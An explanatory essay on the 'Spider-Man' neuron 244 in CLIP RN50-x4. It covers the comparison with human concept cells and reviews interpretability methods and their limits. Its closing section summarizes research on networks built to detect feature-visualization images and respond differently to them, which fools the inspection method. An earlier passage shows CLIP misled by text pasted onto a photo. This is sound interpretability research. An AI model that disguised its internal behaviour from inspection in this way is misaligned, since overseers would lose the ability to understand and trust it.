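# The Spider-Man neuron in CLIP and the evidence for it

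## CLIP's image model and the brain cells it was compared with

In March 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported in the online journal *Distill* on neuron 244, an artificial neuron in OpenAI's image model CLIP RN50-x4. They found that it fires for photographs of spiders and Spider-Man costumes, for comics and drawings, and for images of the word "spider". They compared it to human brain cells that fire for one famous person across photographs, drawings and the written name.

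An artificial neuron is a small calculation inside a neural network. Its output for a given input is its activation, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the two embeddings have the same length. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives the dot product. A high dot product means that CLIP predicts a good match between the image and the caption.

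OpenAI trained the two sides together on images and captions from the internet, using a contrastive loss. The training program takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes a score for every possible pairing, N × N scores in all. For image i, the loss is

−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

where s_ij is the rescaled dot product of image i with caption j. The loss is small only if the image's own caption scores well above every other caption in the batch. The program does the same sum from the captions' side, then adjusts both networks slightly to bring the loss down. Nobody sorts the pictures into categories beforehand.

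The vision side therefore learns to recognize whatever helps it tell one caption from another. "A man at a microphone" fits many photographs, but the real caption probably includes the man's name. Goh and colleagues point out that a human captioner has to recognize the sport and perhaps the players in a stadium photograph, and would struggle to caption a picture of a politician speaking without knowing who the politician was. A network that can recognize words in an image will also find the right caption more often, because the caption of a poster or book cover often repeats the words on it.

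CLIP can rely too heavily on writing in an image. When Goh and colleagues laid the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP's ability to read is also limited. OpenAI had filtered the training data to English. Goh and colleagues found some words in other languages that the model connected to their meaning, but none in a non-Latin script.

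"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also gives a more general explanation for the abstract neurons. Networks trained on text tend to develop features for broad topics. For the outputs of CLIP's language and vision sides to match, either the language side has to lose those features or the vision side has to develop visual versions of them. An earlier experimental version of the model was trained to predict text piece by piece instead, and its features looked much the same. This suggests that the captions matter more than the contrastive loss.

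### From pixels to neuron 244

CLIP comes in several sizes. Goh and colleagues found neurons of this kind in every size they examined, but focused on the mid-sized RN50-x4. Its image model is an enlarged ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and each later layer applies more filters to the previous layer's results.

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis on neurons in the same model, gives the model's dimensions. The input image is 288 by 288 pixels, and the last convolutional layer produces a 9 by 9 grid with 2,560 numbers at each position. Neighboring positions are 32 pixels apart in the original image, but each depends on an area much wider than 32 pixels. A final operation, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

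The model still has to boil 81 positions down to one embedding, and it does this by attention pooling. It averages the 81 columns of numbers, compares each column with that average, and gives each position i a weight A_i, with all the weights adding up to one. In simplified form the embedding is then

y = W_o W_v Σ_i A_i x_i

where x_i is the column of 2,560 numbers at position i, and W_o and W_v are matrices fixed during training. (The real layer runs 40 of these weightings in parallel.) The result has 640 numbers, and this is what the model compares with the caption's embedding. If the weights A_i stay the same, doubling one channel's numbers doubles that channel's contribution to the embedding. So a neuron in this layer is very close to the model's output, with only the pooling in between.

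*Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), starts with the simplest kind of network, where a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs a single number. In a convolutional network, many researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter, which outputs a map of numbers across the image. Others call that a channel and use "neuron" for one position on the map. Goh and colleagues use it for the whole filter, so neuron 244 is channel 244 of the 2,560. This filter is applied at 81 positions and produces 81 outputs per image. Bocini takes the largest of them as the image's activation.

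The network's design matters for the comparison with the brain because it explains only some of what neuron 244 can do. The same filter runs across the whole picture, so the neuron can respond to a spider in the left corner much as it would to one in the right corner. The network had to learn to connect a photograph of a spider with a drawing of one or with the printed word "spider".

When Goh and colleagues say a neuron "responds to text", they mean text that appears as pixels in the image, with only CLIP's vision side involved. CLIP's language side also handles words, but they found its agreement with the vision side less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce that agreement. They suggested that if the language side has a human parallel, it may be closer to hearing a name than to seeing one.

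### The Halle Berry cell

The brain cells in the comparison come from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), a study of eight epilepsy patients whom drugs had not helped. Surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in the patients' brains for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began, choosing the locations on clinical grounds alone. The researchers used fine wires at the electrode tips to record from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is central to memory.

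In a morning screening session, a patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The team quickly identified the pictures that had triggered a response in at least one cell. Later sessions used three to eight different views of each subject in those pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and a session lasted about half an hour.

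The researchers recorded 993 units in 21 sessions: 343 single cells and 650 "multi-units", which are signals they could not separate into individual cells. They counted a unit as responsive if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its baseline, with at least two spikes. 132 units met this standard, and on average each responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

The team tested whether a unit responded to a subject rather than to one particular photograph by measuring how well its firing separated all the pictures of that subject from the rest. A score of 1 meant perfect separation and 0.5 meant none. They then repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. A unit passed if the real subject scored higher than all 99 groups, and 51 units did. Most responded to a person, but five responded to animals, including spiders.

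The best-known cell relevant to this comparison was in the right anterior hippocampus of one patient. It fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry and for a drawing of her, but not for other drawings. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, her title role in a film, but not for pictures of Catwoman that did not show her. The words "Halle Berry" on the screen made it fire too. Its separation score was 0.99.

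The team tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only 8 of the 132 responsive units fired selectively for both an individual and the matching name. The share was higher in a later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events*, where 86 of 314 selective units also responded to the written name. A cell that responds to both may not respond to them equally. In later recordings with repeated pictures and names, researchers could seldom tell from a cell's firing which picture of a person the patient was seeing, but could more often tell a picture from a name.

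One case in the 2005 data is perhaps the best evidence that these cells respond to more than visual likeness. A patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A unit in that patient's hippocampus fired for pictures of both buildings and for the words "Sydney Opera", but not for the words "Eiffel Tower". The buildings look somewhat alike, which could explain the response to both sets of pictures but not the response to the words.

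### Why these are not "grandmother cells"

The patient's Halle Berry cell may also have responded to other things. Neuroscientists call a hypothetical cell that represents one person and nothing else a grandmother cell. The name goes back to an idea of Jerome Lettvin's in the 1960s. He told students about a fictional surgeon who cured a patient's obsession with the mother by removing every "mother cell" from the patient's brain. Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed something similar at about the same time, under the name "gnostic" cells. On the opposing view, the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern across a great many cells, each of which also helps represent other things.

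Quian Quiroga and colleagues placed their cells between the two. They argued that the firing was too selective for a fully distributed code, since most cells responded to almost nothing shown on the screen. But they explicitly declined to say that any cell coded for only one thing. Eight of the 51 units had responded to two different individuals or objects, and half an hour of testing covers a tiny portion of what a person could be shown.

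Their remaining reason is statistical. Suppose that a patient can recognize 10,000 people and things, and that each cell codes for exactly one of them. A set of about 94 pictures would then include the right subject for fewer than one cell in a hundred, or around nine of the 993. The team found 51, even by their strictest test. My numbers are open to dispute because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that patients were likely to know, but the gap suggests that a typical cell responds to more than one subject.

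The "Jennifer Aniston" cell from the same study supports this. It fired for all seven pictures of the actress by herself and for none of the other 80 pictures in the set. According to a later review, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston. If the researchers had not shown Kudrow, the cell would have looked more selective than it was.

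*An extension of the localist representation theory* disagrees with the cautious reading and argues that grandmother cells are widespread in the brain. It cites cells that respond to a person's picture, written name and spoken name, including one that responded to all three for the television host Oprah Winfrey. That cell also fired, less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg, which counts against the idea that it stands for Winfrey alone. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, calls these highly specific neurons "concept cells" and says they play a key role in forming memories.

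### Doubts about the test pictures

In a passage of Feucht and Bau's notes marked as personal opinion, Feucht writes that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the 2005 study's five authors, now doubts this line of work. Feucht cites a 2019 paper by Kreiman but does not give his reasons. Feucht also finds it "a little bit weird" to compare CLIP's neurons to brain cells whose own interpretation is disputed.

The choice of test pictures is an obvious reason for doubt, and other work involving Kreiman addresses it. For *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao, Kreiman and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area that deals with complex shapes and objects. Instead of showing a fixed set of photographs, they had a neural network generate images and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful candidates, to search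 for whatever made a cell fire most. They did this because ordinary experiments can only test images that exist and that a researcher thought to include (Medical Xpress, 2019). If a cell responds most to something nobody would think of, a set of celebrity photographs won't reveal it, and the researcher will name the cell after whichever photograph drew the strongest response.

Defenders of concept cells had partly answered this worry years earlier. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a 2014 review, points out that the pictures of each person varied in background, pose and clothing, and that some cells also fired for the spoken name. A shared patch of color or a hairstyle cannot explain a response to a sound. I find this convincing against the idea that the cells detect some visual detail, but it does not address the other half of the worry, that a cell can respond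 to Halle Berry's face and name and respond just as strongly to fifty things nobody showed the patient. The monkey study does not settle that either, since it examined a different brain area in a different species.

An artificial neuron is much easier to test because there is no half-hour limit, and anyone with a copy of the model can run as many images through it as they like. Someone still has to decide which images to run and which responses to take seriously.

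### An artificial Halle Berry neuron from 2017

Before Goh and colleagues, Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017) compared an artificial neuron with the Halle Berry cell in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*. Their network took two inputs, a 64 by 64 pixel color photograph of a face and a 128 by 16 pixel grayscale image of the person's printed name. Three layers processed the face and two processed the name, with a joint layer on top. The network had to reconstruct both inputs while keeping as few neurons active as possible. Neurons in the same layer suppressed one another, and higher layers sent corrections back down.

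The training and test data held 5,763 faces of 2,189 people. Kim and colleagues had raised the number of Halle Berry pictures to 370, second only to George W. Bush with 530, because they thought a frequent face was more likely to get its own neuron. They reported that neurons responding to both a person's face and name emerged in this network, but not in a standard feed-forward autoencoder they built for comparison. The autoencoder had neither the suppression nor the feedback.

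So an artificial neuron that responded to both a face and a printed name already existed in 2017, and it too received the name as pixels. But its designers fed faces and names through separate channels and joined them in a layer built for that purpose. CLIP's image model has a single input, with no part reserved for names, and its convolutional layers get no feedback from higher layers. Whatever links a spider to the word "spider" in neuron 244 developed inside this one network, from pictures and captions that nobody had organized around spiders or Spider-Man.

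## What Goh et al. showed for neuron 244 and how they read it

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found neuron 244 by looking through dataset examples, the existing images that activate a neuron most strongly. Petrov had written the software that collected these at scale. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), this was the original "Spider-Man" neuron, and the two then found many more that responded to a subject in several forms. Nick Cammarata, another member of the team, drew the comparison to brain cells that frames the whole article.

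### Photographs, drawings and words

The article opens by comparing neuron 244 with the Halle Berry cell and an older artificial neuron, neuron 483 in InceptionV1. Google trained InceptionV1 to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Goh and colleagues describe neuron 483 as a generic person detector.

| Kind of image | Halle Berry cell | Neuron 244 | InceptionV1 neuron 483 |
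|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man costumes and spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Comics and drawings of Spider-Man, spider-themed icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and other words | No significant response |

Even among the photographs, a man in a red and blue suit looks very different from a spider, apart from the emblem on his chest and perhaps the web pattern. Color may explain some of the response to the costume. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), drawing on Goh's account, reported that the neuron might fire even for certain patches of red and blue that CLIP connects with the character. But color can't explain the response to a spider, and it probably doesn't explain the response to a spider-themed icon.

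The response to writing is the most striking, because the letters of "spider" don't look like a spider or a superhero. But the word is only the animal's name, whereas the Halle Berry cell fired for the actress's full name. In the comparison, Goh et al. mention other words that fire neuron 244 but don't list them.

Goh et al. use neuron 483 in InceptionV1 to show that earlier image models had neurons for people that did not respond to drawings or text. It is a good illustration but a loose control, because InceptionV1 had different training data and a different task from CLIP, and a neuron for people in general is not the natural counterpart of a neuron for one character. A closer test would check whether an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for photographs of spiders also fires for spider icons and the printed word "spider". Goh et al. allow that earlier models may contain similar neurons that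 nobody has discovered.

The pictures in the Halle Berry column are illustrations too. They are sharper replacements for the pictures in the 2005 paper, which themselves stood in for what the patients saw.

In a later passage on neurons for people, the team describes a "Spiderman neuron", presumably neuron 244, though the passage doesn't repeat the number. It fires for the hero in his mask and also "knows his secret identity, Peter Parker", meaning that it fires when Parker appears. The passage doesn't make clear whether he appears as an actor's unmasked face, a drawing or a printed name, and recognizing each would be a quite different ability. The neuron also fires for heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films, whether they appear in photographs, in drawings or by name.

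### Ranking existing images

To collect dataset examples, a program runs every image in a collection through the model, records the neuron's activation for each and sorts the images from highest activation to lowest. A researcher then looks for what the top images have in common.

Which images activate neuron 244 most strongly depends on the collection searched. OpenAI published dataset examples for CLIP on its website Microscope, drawing on ImageNet and on YFCC, a very large collection of Flickr photographs and videos. ImageNet's 1,000 standard categories include six kinds of spider but no superheroes, so a ranking of ImageNet alone will probably make neuron 244 look more like a spider detector than a ranking of web images would. For some of their other neurons, Goh and colleagues also had images held back from CLIP's training data, which are a better guide to the inputs a neuron receives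 in normal use.

### Making an image that fires the neuron

Feature visualization creates a new image instead of ranking existing ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain the method, which relies on the fact that a program can calculate how a tiny change to any pixel would affect the neuron's activation. It starts from random noise, nudges all the pixels in the direction that makes the neuron fire more, and repeats this many times. In its simplest form each step is

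x_new = x + η ∇a(x)

where x is the current image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, ∇a(x) lists the effect of every pixel on that activation, and η sets the size of the step. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network. Here the network stays fixed and only the image changes.

Olah and his coauthors argue that optimizing an image to activate a neuron helps separate what causes the neuron to fire from what often appears alongside that cause. For example, pictures of Spider-Man often include skyscrapers. If skyscrapers appear in many of a neuron's top images, we can't tell from the ranking whether they contribute to its activation. Optimization favors adding a skyscraper only if doing so raises the activation.

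On its own, the method mostly fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that make the neuron fire strongly but never occur in real pictures. Olah and his coauthors don't fully understand why, but they suspect that the patterns come partly from the steps where a network skips or merges neighboring positions. These steps create checkerboard patterns in the calculated effect of each pixel on the neuron.

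Researchers therefore add restrictions, known as regularization, to keep the image legible:

- **Penalizing fine detail.** The program blurs the image at every step, or subtracts points for large differences between neighboring pixels. This removes noise, but it also discourages real edges.
- **Moving the image around.** Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly at random. A pattern that only works when every pixel is in exactly the right place no longer helps.
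- **Using a model of real images.** A second network, trained on real pictures, keeps the result realistic. These images look the most like photographs, but it can be hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

At each step, the program can also adjust the image's coarse and fine patterns instead of individual pixels, with a scaling that keeps the fine ones from dominating. Any image is still possible, but the search is much more likely to end at a legible one.

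An image made with few restrictions reflects the network alone, but may look like nothing a person would recognize. Heavy restrictions make it look natural, but some of that natural look comes from the restrictions rather than the network. Feature visualization worked well enough on CLIP RN50-x4, but Goh and colleagues had trouble with the largest CLIP models and could not explain why.

### One kind of trigger at a time

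Neuron 244 is especially hard to visualize with this method because a photograph of a spider, a costumed man and a printed word can all activate it. Goh and colleagues call these different kinds of trigger "facets". When a neuron has several facets, ordinary feature visualization tends either to superimpose them all in an unintelligible image or to show one and omit the rest.

A single optimized image can mislead even for a simpler neuron. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, the first image showed eyes and downward curves, so the neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and its dataset examples included a spoon with a similar color and texture.

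Asking for variety has a drawback, which is that the program may add irrelevant things just to make the images differ. Goh developed another approach, faceted feature visualization, in which the researcher chooses a theme such as faces, logos or text. The program first collects images of that theme and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell them from ordinary pictures. The probe looks at activations in one of the network's lower layers. The program then searches for the image x that maximizes

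f(g(x)) + w · ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

The symbols stand for the following:

- g is the part of the network from the pixels up to that lower layer, so g(x) is the list of activations there.
- f is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the chosen neuron, so f(g(x)) is the neuron's own activation.
- ∇f(g(x)) lists how much the neuron's activation would change with a small change in each lower-layer activation.
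- ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
- w holds the probe's weights. An entry is high if that lower-layer activation is typical of the theme.
- The dot after w multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

The left-hand term rewards any image that fires the neuron. The right-hand term adds a bonus for lower-layer activations that belong to the theme and also help to fire the neuron. Suppose the theme is faces, and one lower-layer activation detects eyes, with a value of 3 and a probe weight of 2. A simpler objective, f(g(x)) + w · g(x), would give it a bonus of 6 even if it had no effect on the chosen neuron. The faceted version also multiplies by that effect, so the bonus would be 2 × 3 × 0 = 0.

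Goh and colleagues tried the simpler objective and got much worse images. They think the extra factor filters out whatever is irrelevant to the neuron. They used two public collections of faces for the face theme, and a collection of scene photographs for architecture, indoor scenes and nature.

The method answers narrow questions well, such as what sort of face would make this neuron fire. It is weaker evidence that the neuron responds to faces in the first place, because the researcher asked for a face.

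### Words turned into pictures

To find which words activate a neuron, the team rendered English words as images, ran them through CLIP's vision side and ranked them by activation. Chelsea Voss did this with dictionary words after finishing a study of how writing in an image can fool the model. For neuron 244, the article gives the results only as "spider" and others.

This kind of ranking is easy to interpret when the top words belong together. For 64 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50-x4, all five top words were geographic, which is unlikely to be chance. But some words will rank highest even for a neuron that barely responds to writing. To show that the word "spider" fires neuron 244, we also need to compare the neuron's activation for the word with its activation for a photograph of a spider.

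Images of words also look very much alike. Goh and colleagues compared the model's activations for two different words and got a similarity of about 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, because both were black letters on a white background. This shared appearance should affect all words about equally, so it does little harm to the ranking, but it would matter a great deal when judging a single word by itself.

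The team also used text feature visualization, a separate tool with a similar name, which uses CLIP's language side. A program starts with some text and repeatedly changes it to better match the chosen neuron. The results are often half gibberish. For a neuron that fires for shocked faces, one result began "omg!" and continued with a garbled word containing "shocked". This method shows which captions go with a neuron's activity, but it does not test whether the vision side can read.

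### What anyone could look up on Microscope

Microscope already covered several older vision models when the team began work on CLIP. OpenAI had built it because visualizing a whole network could take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics chips, and looking up one neuron by hand took minutes. The site cut that lookup to seconds. Every neuron also had its own web address, so a researcher who called a neuron a car detector could link to it, and others could check the claim immediately.

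When the article came out in March 2021, OpenAI released feature visualizations, dataset examples and text feature visualizations for every neuron in RN50-x4. It also released the model, so outsiders could run their own images through neuron 244. A small code package for reproducing some of the article's diagrams was also public. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the package as last updated on March 21, 2021.

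This openness mattered because the team chose which neurons to feature. Readers could look at the other neurons to judge whether the examples were typical and to find things the article had mentioned only briefly. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a study of harmful content in collections of captioned images, repeated the finding about neuron 244 and used Microscope to examine neuron 1543. The optimized image, the top dataset examples and the best-matching text were all plainly sexual. The researchers took this as an indirect look at CLIP's training data, which OpenAI had not released.

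Goh and colleagues had already mentioned an "erotic" neuron, and one of its best-matching texts contained the same odd phrase that the outside researchers found for neuron 1543, so it was probably the same neuron. Microscope added the rest of the evidence, which readers could examine without relying on the team's label. The outside study did not retest neuron 244, so its description of that neuron is not independent confirmation.

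The original Microscope site was no longer available by August 2025, according to Bocini, who built a replacement. A year later, OpenAI's page about Microscope still linked to the old site and had no closure notice. The replacement covers all 2,560 neurons in the same layer. For each, it shows the 100 ImageNet images with the highest activations, one feature visualization, maps of where in the image the neuron fired, and basic statistics. Bocini's own experiments covered ten neurons, not including 244.

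The images behind the new browser are also available as the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, where each neuron has its own folder and each file name includes the activation. Anyone should therefore be able to look up activation values for neuron 244 that the 2021 article left out, though only for ImageNet pictures. In May 2026 the preview on the dataset's web page was broken and showed nothing beyond neuron 0.

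### How many neurons make this much sense

To see how common interpretable neurons like 244 were, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, meaning they could recognize what the neuron responded to. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things that each made sense separately. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

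The counts are 38, 9 and 3 neurons. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%, but even the low end is a clear majority.

The interval accounts for chance in which 50 neurons were sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them. The article gives no rule for what counted as interpretable and doesn't mention outside judges. Someone who looks at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, with the aim of naming it, will often find a name. The sample is still good evidence that neuron 244 is not a rare exception, since most of the sampled neurons also looked meaningful to the people who knew the model best.

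### A topic rather than a person

Goh and colleagues thought the term "grandmother neuron" was a poor fit for neurons like 244, because these neurons also fire, more weakly, for related things. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires for Michelle Obama, and one for morning also fires for pictures of breakfast. They did not claim that neuron 244 stands only for Spider-Man. They were also wary of the term "concept neuron", since it might encourage people to read too much into an artificial neuron.

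Goh et al. described neuron 244 as "something like the visual version of a topic feature". In a model trained on text, a topic feature is a number that goes up whenever the text is about a certain subject, whichever words it uses. For example, a passage about Spider-Man might mention Peter Parker, a villain or a web without naming the hero. A visual topic feature does the same for images. On this reading, neuron 244 fires for anything that people tend to write about together with Spider-Man, and the costume is one of the strongest cases.

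The reported responses fit a neuron for things associated with Spider-Man better than a detector for one character. This reading explains why the neuron responds to the villains, to Peter Parker out of costume, and to spiders. It also fits the way CLIP learned, from captions in which all these things appear together.

The team also warned that CLIP does not have a neuron for everything it recognizes. Most of the people it can identify have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them with combinations of neurons. OpenAI noted that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. Chance also affects which people get a neuron. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found one in every CLIP model, so another training run might well have produced a model that recognized Spider-Man without a neuron like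 244.

The topic reading rules out very little, because almost anything that fires the neuron can be called related to Spider-Man after the fact. The reading becomes testable if it predicts that closely related images fire the neuron more than distantly related ones. Goh et al. checked this for the Trump neuron by labelling images from across its whole range of activations, but they reported no such sample for neuron 244.

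They reported no activation values for neuron 244 either, so readers can't tell from the article whether a costume activates it twice as strongly as a spider or about the same, or whether the word "spider" comes close to either. Nor did they report an ablation, in which a researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero and looks for changes in the model's output. Most of their evidence concerns what makes the neuron fire, but they also used the activations of CLIP's neurons in a simple classifier that sorts ImageNet pictures. OpenAI reported that the "Spider-Man" neuron also detects spiders and matters a good deal when this classifier identifies a "barn spider". The researchers trained the classifier separately, so the result doesn't show how much CLIP's own matching of images and captions depends on neuron 244.

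## Whether the images that fire a neuron most show what it detects

The case for calling neuron 244 a Spider-Man neuron rests mostly on images that make it fire unusually strongly. Defenders say that dataset examples, optimized images and rendered words have different weaknesses, so a label that fits all three is probably right. Sceptics reply that all three show only the neuron's strongest responses, and that a person then has to decide what the images have in common.

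### How the methods check one another

Dataset examples are real images, so they contain clutter that optimized images are meant to leave out. Rendered words are the most controlled of the three because researchers can change the letters while keeping the font and background the same.

Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for both cars and cats. The photographs alone could not show whether it responds to two unrelated things or to a shared detail, since a cat's eyes look a bit like headlights. But the images optimized to activate the neuron contained a complete cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. The team concluded that the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

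The same reasoning helps with neuron 244, since neither color nor letter shapes could explain all of its responses. The agreement among the three methods can't show which images activate the neuron moderately, because all three skip those images.

### A million invented images

Take an invented collection of a million images, of which 100 show Spider-Man, and an invented neuron that responds to them like this:

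| Activation | Images | Of these, images of Spider-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 2,000 | 60 |
| Low or zero | 997,980 | 20 |

The 20 images that activate the neuron most all show Spider-Man, but 1,940 of the 2,000 images at moderate activation show something else, perhaps football shirts, comic covers and garden spiders.

Precision measures what share of the images that fire the neuron show Spider-Man, and recall measures what share of all Spider-Man images fire it. If only very high activations count as firing, precision is 20 out of 20, or 100%, but recall is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If moderate activations count too, recall rises to 80%, but precision falls to 80 out of 2,020, or about 4%.

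A moderate activation is still informative despite its low precision. In this example, 3% of the images at that level show Spider-Man, compared with 0.01% of the whole collection, so a moderate activation makes Spider-Man 300 times as likely. Any one of those images still probably doesn't show him.

### The fuller test of the Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues knew about this problem and ran a stronger test on their Donald Trump neuron. They took its activations before the ReLU, which can be negative, divided their range into equal intervals, and sampled a fixed number of images from each. For samples like this, they had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme intervals. Someone then sorted the roughly 650 sampled images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron.

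Of the images that activated the Trump neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% related to Trump. These could include caricatures and political symbols as well as photographs. Pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly, while rainbow flags and the video game *Fortnite* produced negative activations.

The team warned that such a plot shows precision but not recall. Most images in the collection have activations near zero, so if some pictures of Trump failed to fire the neuron, they would be hard to notice among the rest. In a second test, the team chose images by subject. They searched the web for photographs of each of eleven people giving a speech at a microphone, removed those without a clear view of the face, and compared the median activation for each person. Trump's was the highest. This test comes closer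 to measuring recall, although it depends on which pictures the search engine returns.

In a similar sample of more than 400 images for an East Africa neuron, flags, country names and other explicit national associations produced the strongest activations, but medium activations seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Medium activations are much more common than strong ones, so someone who looked only at the top images would have missed what the neuron responds to most of the time.

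The article includes three samples of this kind, for the Trump, East Africa and "mental illness" neurons. Neuron 244 could resemble the Trump neuron and respond more weakly to things connected with Spider-Man, or it could respond to a different subject when it fires at medium strength, as the East Africa neuron does.

### Predicting a neuron's response from its examples

If a neuron's top images show what it detects, people who study them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

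Participants were right 82% of the time after studying optimized images and 92% of the time after studying photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Only ten people took part in this experiment, but the gap was wider in a second one with 23 people, who were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with optimized images. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not score significantly higher on neurons picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones.

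Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how a network handles natural images, so the test should use them. On that view, photographs of costumes and spiders are better evidence about neuron 244 than an optimized image, and the neuron's label is almost as well supported without the optimized image. But the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of each neuron's response, so the experiment did not test intermediate responses.

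Optimized images are supposed to be better than photographs at isolating what causes a neuron to fire. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowd workers and two of the study's authors. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more. Anyone who knows what causes the neuron to fire should be able to tell which patch reduces its activation more.

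People who saw optimized images as examples answered correctly 68% of the time. Other kinds of examples, including ordinary photographs, gave 66% to 67%, and people who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. Always picking the copy where the main object was easier to see gave 63%. The test was fairly rough, since a patch of fixed size and shape may cover only part of what matters, but it could have shown a large advantage for optimized images over photographs, and the difference was only one or two percentage points.

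If an optimized image for neuron 244 contained no skyscrapers, that would be only modest evidence that skyscrapers don't affect the neuron's activation. Researchers could test this more directly by covering the skyscrapers in real photographs and measuring how the activation changes, which wouldn't require anyone to interpret an image.

Both studies used InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine models and more than 1,900 participants. Two of the models were versions of CLIP, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but RN50-x4 was not included. Participants did better with photographs than with optimized images in all seven models where the researchers compared them, and their accuracy with photographs was about 80%. In both CLIP models, people found later layers easier to interpret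 than earlier ones. That is mildly encouraging for interpreting neuron 244, which is in the last convolutional layer.

The researchers then ran a harder version of the task on two of the models, the standard ResNet-50 and the CLIP one, asking about photographs at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the strongest ones. That is still high, but in a collection of a million images about 10,000 would rank above it. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs. It fell almost to chance when they were optimized images, which the researchers tried only on the standard ResNet-50. Neurons that people had found easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

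The researchers checked the spread of activations in 15 random InceptionV1 neurons and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This counts against the possible objection that the harder task is unfair because strong and moderate activations are separate kinds of response.

This is the most relevant prediction experiment for neuron 244 because it includes a model closely related to RN50-x4. "Spider-Man" may still be an accurate name for what fires the neuron most strongly. But people who have seen only the images that fire it most probably can't say much about how it responds to the far more numerous images that fire it less.

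### Optimized images that mislead

An optimized image can also completely misrepresent what a neuron detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks designed to make feature visualization misleading. They took an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that tells photographs from optimized images. This is easy because optimization starts from noise and the result never looks quite natural. A new neuron copies the feather neuron when the input is a photograph and the doughnut neuron when it is an optimized image. Feature visualization therefore produces a doughnut for a neuron that, in real photographs, responds only to feathers.

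When the researchers did this to every neuron in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a second method, which needed no classifier. Optimized images usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that switch on only at those extreme levels. Optimizing an image for any of the 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly the same result, and the network's accuracy did not change.

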